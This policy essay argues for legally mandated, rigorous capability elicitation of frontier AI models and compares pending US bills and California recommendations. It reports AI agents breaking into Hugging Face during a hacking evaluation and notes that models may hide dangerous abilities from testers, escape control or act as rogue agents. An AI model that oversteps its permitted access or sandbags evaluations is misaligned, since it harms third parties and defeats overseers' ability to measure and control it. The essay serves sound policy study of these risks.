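Outside the EU, a developer that doesn't want a strong outside test of its model can usually refuse one. In the autumn of 2026 several members of Congress, the governor of California and the chief executive of Anthropic all put forward plans to make testing compulsory. Most of the public debate has been about who should test and who may block a model. The case for also regulating how hard the testers try has five premises:

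1. Decisions about powerful models often rest on negative results, meaning that testers looked for a dangerous ability and didn't find it.
2. Weak elicitation makes negative results unreliable.
3. Competition rewards developers for weak elicitation.
4. Voluntary promises to do better don't hold under commercial pressure.
5. A law can specify a duty to elicit well, and someone can check whether developers meet it.

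If all five are true, the law should require strong elicitation from developers of the most capable models, provided this prevents enough harm to justify the cost.

### Whether the premises are true

Negative results matter most when a developer wants to show that its model is below a threshold. If the developer already accepts that the model is above it, the decision depends on the safeguards, and more elicitation may change little. A law could therefore let a developer skip the hardest tests if it adopts the safeguards for a model above the threshold.

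The evidence that weak elicitation makes negative results unreliable is good but uneven. AISI found hacking abilities with larger token budgets that it had missed with smaller ones, but extra training barely changed gpt-oss's hacking scores. A low score from a weak test may therefore be correct, but nobody can tell until another team has tested the model with stronger elicitation.

Competition rewards weak elicitation because the developer pays for the test and any delay, while most of the harm from a missed danger falls on other people. Suppose thorough elicitation costs $6 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a dangerous ability. If it does, delay and safeguards cost the developer another $200 million. If the ability goes unnoticed, the expected harm is $1 billion, of which the developer would bear 5%. On average, thorough testing costs the developer $26 million and prevents $100 million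 of harm, but saves the developer only $5 million. The developer would therefore lose money on a test that is well worth doing for society.

These figures are invented, but the companies don't really deny the problem. Amodei wrote in September that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees and adds that Amodei's company is winning the race.

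Amodei also describes competition that works the other way. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that other companies then become much more interested in that practice. This may work for practices a recruit can see, such as a published policy or an embedded evaluator, but is unlikely to work for the number of tokens in a hacking test, which hardly anyone outside the safety team knows.

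The record on voluntary promises is mixed. SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their safety frameworks without a clear justification, and OpenAI gave SecureBio four days to test GPT-6 Astra after agreeing to five. But InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. No law required the delay, which will last at least six weeks.

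So the claim that promises never hold is too strong, but the argument for a mandate needs only the weaker claim that they won't hold at every company. InfoCom reports that Amodei himself says even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. Senator Adam Schiff similarly welcomes the companies' interest in embedded evaluators in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), but argues that it takes legislation to require them at every company.

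The most doubtful premise is that someone can check compliance with the duty. The EU Code shows that drafters can write such a duty. But since nobody knows a model's true limit, an inspector can check only how hard the testers tried, by reading their records or by paying a second team to try for a higher score. The argument therefore supports a duty of effort, similar to a doctor's duty to take reasonable care, rather than a duty to get the right answer.

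Someone could accept all of this and still prefer liability to testing rules. In the example above, the company would choose the thorough test in its own interest if it had to bear more than 26% of the harm. Liability also spares officials from deciding how much elicitation is enough. But it works badly when the damage is more than the company could pay, or when victims can't show that a particular model helped the attacker. Both problems are common in the disasters that capability evaluations are meant to help prevent.

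### Immature science and ageing rules

In a June 2026 commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. Part of the institute's complaint is that the blueprint lists obligations as if they could all start at once, when some depend on work that nobody has done.

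A law can require the government to test models before it sets standards. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill, would have the Energy Department begin standardised tests within 90 days, some of them classified. The tests would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update. Under the text on congress.wiki, the government would then have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing rules based on the results. This approach is sensible while the science is immature, but it is slow, and models would keep improving while officials were still learning how to test them.

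Officials are already deciding which models the public gets. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Developers and critics can at least challenge a published method, even a poor one. The science is immature, and a two-point difference on a hacking test may come from luck or a bug. That is a strong reason not to make a model's release depend by law on an exact score, but a much weaker reason not to require developers to report how they tested.

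A closely related worry is that fixed methods will become outdated, which leads some people to favour a different kind of mandate rather than none. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act because it would license outside organisations to assess developers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. A token budget fixed by statute is a good example of the kind of standard he wants to avoid.

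But a law can also be rigid because it gives nobody the power to set standards. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes this objection to a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. The bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and it would override many of the state laws that might have filled the gap.

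### Whether a pass would give false assurance

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models case by case is bound to fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes their warning about "safety-washing", in which companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

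A short calculation shows when they are right. Let p be the chance, before testing, that a model has a dangerous ability, and d the chance that a test finds the ability if it is there. If the test never gives a false alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A clean result lowers that chance to about 20% if the test would find the ability 40% of the time, and to about 4% if the test would find it 90% of the time. Under a law that treats the two results alike, the model would pass in either case despite this difference in risk. If the model can hide the ability from testers, the chance of finding it may be close to zero, and a clean result would then barely lower the 30% estimate.

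The objection is therefore a good argument against a law that requires a test but no particular level of elicitation. It is weaker against a law under which a high score triggers safeguards and a low score gives the company no legal protection. Amodei's November proposals partly take this approach, since companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed all the new rules. The objection applies more strongly to a licence, because by granting one the government tells customers that the model is acceptable.

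Some of those who distrust case-by-case testing would prefer a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress has passed comprehensive rules. According to a bill summary described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their bill covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Someone would have to decide whether a system met that threshold, and a company could stay below it by testing badly. A limit on training computation would avoid that problem, because a regulator can measure computation without having to elicit the model's capabilities. But it would catch harmless models, and it wouldn't stop people from making existing models more capable with better scaffolds.

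### When the test is the danger

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) cites OpenAI's explanation that the incident happened in an internal evaluation that prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation. A law requiring more of these tests, with stronger models and fewer refusals, could cause more such incidents.

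The danger a test adds depends on what outsiders could do without it. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, fine-tuning a copy for biology creates something others will soon be able to make. If the model is closed and outsiders can't fine-tune it, the same test creates a dangerous copy that otherwise wouldn't exist. A mandate should therefore include rules for containing the test and deleting the copy afterwards.

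Letting developers adopt the safeguards in advance instead of running the hardest tests would also reduce the number of dangerous copies. But a model far above the threshold may need more than the safeguards designed for one just over it, so a regulator could restrict this option to models that score only slightly above their predecessors on ordinary tests.

### Foreign and open-weight models

An American law can't make a Chinese developer fine-tune its model before putting the weights online. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones in September. If the estimate is right, keeping a dangerous ability out of an American product may delay public access to it by only a few months.

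A few months can still be useful. If a strong test shows that a closed model can find a type of flaw in banking software, banks have roughly four months to fix it before free models can find it too. A weak test would miss the ability and give banks no warning. However, the Mozilla figure is for general capability, and the gap may be smaller for a particular dangerous skill.

The other worry is that testing will make American companies lose their lead. President Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. A 60-day review would take up about half of a four-month lead, but the company could keep developing its next model during the review. Each release would come up to two months late, and the delay would not grow from one model to the next. A rule that stopped the company from using a new model to build its successor could set the company back further, since every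 generation might add another delay. Amodei, who favours such a rule, would combine it with tighter controls on China's access to chips and its remote use of data centres, to protect the lead.

The companies asking for regulation also stand to gain from it. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware that many of their safety concerns are genuine, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper models. Expensive tests for everyone would hurt their smaller competitors most. Anthropic's framework addresses this by covering only companies that develop very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. This protects small companies, but a smaller developer of a dangerous open-weight model could be exempt. Cheap screening tests for models just below the cut-off would close some of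 this gap.

### Tests that come too late

A review before release does nothing about harm that a model causes while its developer is still training or testing it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, shows that drafters can miss this. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill would apparently not have covered the breach that prompted it, which began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

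The law could require earlier testing, but a model changes continuously during training, and nobody can spend a month testing every checkpoint. A workable rule might require light tests at intervals and full elicitation before the company uses the model on its own systems. Accidents could still happen during the elicitation itself, and only containment can prevent those.

### Four ways to write the duty

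A legislature can write the elicitation methods into the statute, set a general standard and leave the details to guidance, give a regulator the power to run its own tests, or make developers disclose how they elicited the model's capabilities. The table applies each design to Team A from the invented example, which used a plain prompt and one attempt per task.

| Design | What the law might require | What happens to Team A's developer | Main weakness |
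|---|---|---|---|
| Methods fixed in statute | Fine-tune a helpful-only version and allow 50 million tokens per attempt | It breaks the law | Legislators have to amend the statute when methods change |
| General standard with technical guidance | State-of-the-art elicitation, with current methods listed in guidance | It breaks the law if the guidance rules out plain prompts | Lawyers can argue about how much is enough |
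| Regulator's power to test | Give the agency access for a stronger test when it asks | Its score stands unless the agency tests the model | Depends on the agency's skill and how often it tests |
| Disclosure | Report the model version, budget, attempts and any fine-tuning | It complies, but readers can see how weak the test was | A developer can admit to weak tests and carry on |

Fixed methods are the easiest to enforce, but they waste effort because the right amount differs so much between subjects. A compulsory budget of 50 million tokens would make sense for hacking but add almost nothing on HealthBench. Developers would also have little reason to use a better method that wasn't on the required list.

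A general standard adapts better, but somebody has to write the guidance and keep it current. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the standards agency NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies jointly define hazard levels for AI and publish them within six months, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. That would help with the lack of agreed thresholds, but the guidance would still have to specify how testers should look for the abilities at each level. Otherwise, a developer could keep its model in a low category by testing it badly.

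The power to test makes the other designs much more effective, provided the fines are large enough. Suppose a developer saves $20 million by testing weakly and avoiding a delay. To deter it, the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed $20 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too small even if the state caught every case. The EU's maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million, which would be enough if the regulator caught more than one case in thirty. A small agency could do that with occasional strong tests.

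Disclosure costs the least and is least likely to become outdated, but it works only if someone reads the report and can act on it. The most convincing design combines a general standard with compulsory disclosure and occasional tests by the regulator. The regulator could use the disclosures to identify tests that look weak, and if its own test produced a higher score than the developer's, that would be evidence that the developer had fallen short of the standard.

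### The bills before Congress

None of the pending American proposals is mainly about elicitation. Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills they consider the most serious. The news site MeriTalk covers a fourth, the American AI Security Act, and the law firm Baker Botts summarises Anthropic's draft in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). These accounts describe who would test models and who could block them, but none mentions elicitation or fine-tuning. The bills' detailed wording and the regulations that follow would determine whether Team A's method was good enough.

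| Proposal | Stage in early December 2026 | Who tests or assesses | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Bipartisan discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | One sponsor's rework of a July bill | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
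| American AI Security Act | Introduced in the House | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft, leaked in October | The developer and registered outside evaluators | Commerce can ask a federal court to halt a model |

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills they compare. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release, and the models would have to meet government standards. Of the three bills, it best answers the objection that tests come too late. It could also let the evaluators learn how the company's own staff get the most out of a model.

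The draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Enforcing such a limit requires accurate measurement. If a developer tests one model badly and the next one well, the models' capabilities will seem to have jumped. If it tests both badly, a real jump may go undetected.

The sponsors make different cases for the bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. Jacobs, a Democrat, argues that no industry gets to police itself. Celeste Maloy, a Republican, emphasises clear rules for companies and an outside check on their work. Hashim and colleagues mainly object that most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.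 The government would need some of that time to hire evaluators, so a shorter deadline might produce weaker tests.

The **MONITOR Act**, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a full licensing system. Developers would know that they needed approval and whom to ask, which they don't under the administration's informal approach. Licensing also puts the burden on the company that wants to go ahead, as Barnett and Thiergart wanted in *Declare and Justify*. But the system's value depends on what the verification organisations demand before they support an approval. If they accept a quick test, the licence will give the false assurance that Westover and Sheffield fear.

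Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version of the FRONTIER Act in July. King explains that the licensed organisations would judge whether a developer's safety framework, if followed properly, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. The state laws now in force do not go this far. An auditor in Illinois has to accept a framework that promises only testing with plain prompts, but a licensed organisation under the act could reject it as inadequate.

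The July version also gave the Commerce Secretary emergency powers. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the Secretary could issue an order first and would have to justify it if the developer asked for a hearing. Breaking such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promoted the bill as a way to avoid one-size-fits-all mandates and spare smaller companies red tape.

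The main dispute was over state law. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in areas such as third-party audits. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called an earlier version the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because it overrode so many state laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the July version's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions in a statement published by Capitol Releases, but asked for improvements.

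Trahan's revision, which she summarised on 19 November, would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also add audits of companies that use AI to build new AI, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. For elicitation, a federal minimum has a clear advantage over a federal maximum, because a state could require fine-tuning before Congress was ready to.

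Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Under the bill, developers would give the NSA access to a model before its first release and after substantial modifications, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer has said that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, and he is right about the clearances.

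The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. Sixty days is enough for serious elicitation, including fine-tuning, if the agency gets the right kind of access at the start. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This protects companies from endless delay, but it is also a weakness, because a shortage of testers could lead to a model being released before testing is finished. A company might also benefit from answering questions slowly. Starting the clock only when the agency has everything it needs would remove that incentive.

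Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's draft bill would require large developers to test their models for serious risks and have registered outside evaluators review them regularly. The evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term threat that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

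A capability evaluation probably couldn't meet that test by itself. It might show that a model can write a working attack, but the government would also have to persuade a federal judge that someone was likely to use it soon and do enormous damage. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objects that the judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available.

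The outside evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. They seem almost certain to compete this way on elicitation, since fine-tuning and large token budgets are expensive and make an unwelcome finding more likely.

Hashim acknowledges some of the draft's merits. It deals with companies' security, containment failures and the automation of AI research better than the July FRONTIER Act did. Its requirement for a court order also protects developers from arbitrary decisions, a reasonable concern when officials have been holding back models without published criteria. ARI wants much stronger regulation than Anthropic's draft offers, but it also asks for a fair and clearly defined procedure for restricting a model. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the wording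 on state laws.

### Amodei's principles and California's recommendations

On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation, which go well beyond his company's October draft. As InfoCom and Common Dreams describe them, they are:

1. Developers assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
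3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government can stop training or deployment if capabilities pass certain limits and safeguards haven't kept up.

The last of these depends heavily on elicitation, because a badly tested model may seem below a limit it has already passed. The waiting period could give evaluators time to do the work. Sixty days is about 42 business days, roughly twice the EU Code's example. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days, which is too short for most fine-tuning and scaffold work.

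Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Bullock agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for them, since the only bill it had promoted until then did none of these things. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei presents the five principles as a minimum. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

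Karpf had asked in September whether the industry should police itself at all, and that question applies to these principles too. A company's chief executive can usefully explain which rules his company could accept, but someone who doesn't profit from the answer should decide how much testing is enough.

California may act before Congress does. On 18 November Governor Newsom released recommendations from experts he had convened under an executive order in September. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that under the main recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. California could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design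 its own successors.

If the legislature adopted the recommendations, it could fix the biggest weakness of SB 53, which is that each company decides how thoroughly to test its models. For instance, the state could refuse to accept a test done without fine-tuning the model. The announcement doesn't mention elicitation, so this would depend on how officials wrote the standards.

Newsom has become more willing to require outside checks. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which, according to a California State Assembly analysis, would have required developers to carry out risk assessments subject to third-party auditing before releasing a model. Two years later, after a series of rogue-agent incidents, his experts were asking for something at least as demanding.

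### What could become law

In September Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate.

Those majorities aren't large enough to override a presidential veto. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters of a testing law would need at least 11 Republican senators or the president's signature. That gives bills with Republican backing, such as the SAFE AI Act and the American AI Security Act, an advantage over the MONITOR Act. But if the SAFE AI Act became law in March 2027 on its present timetable, most of its requirements would not apply until September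 2028.
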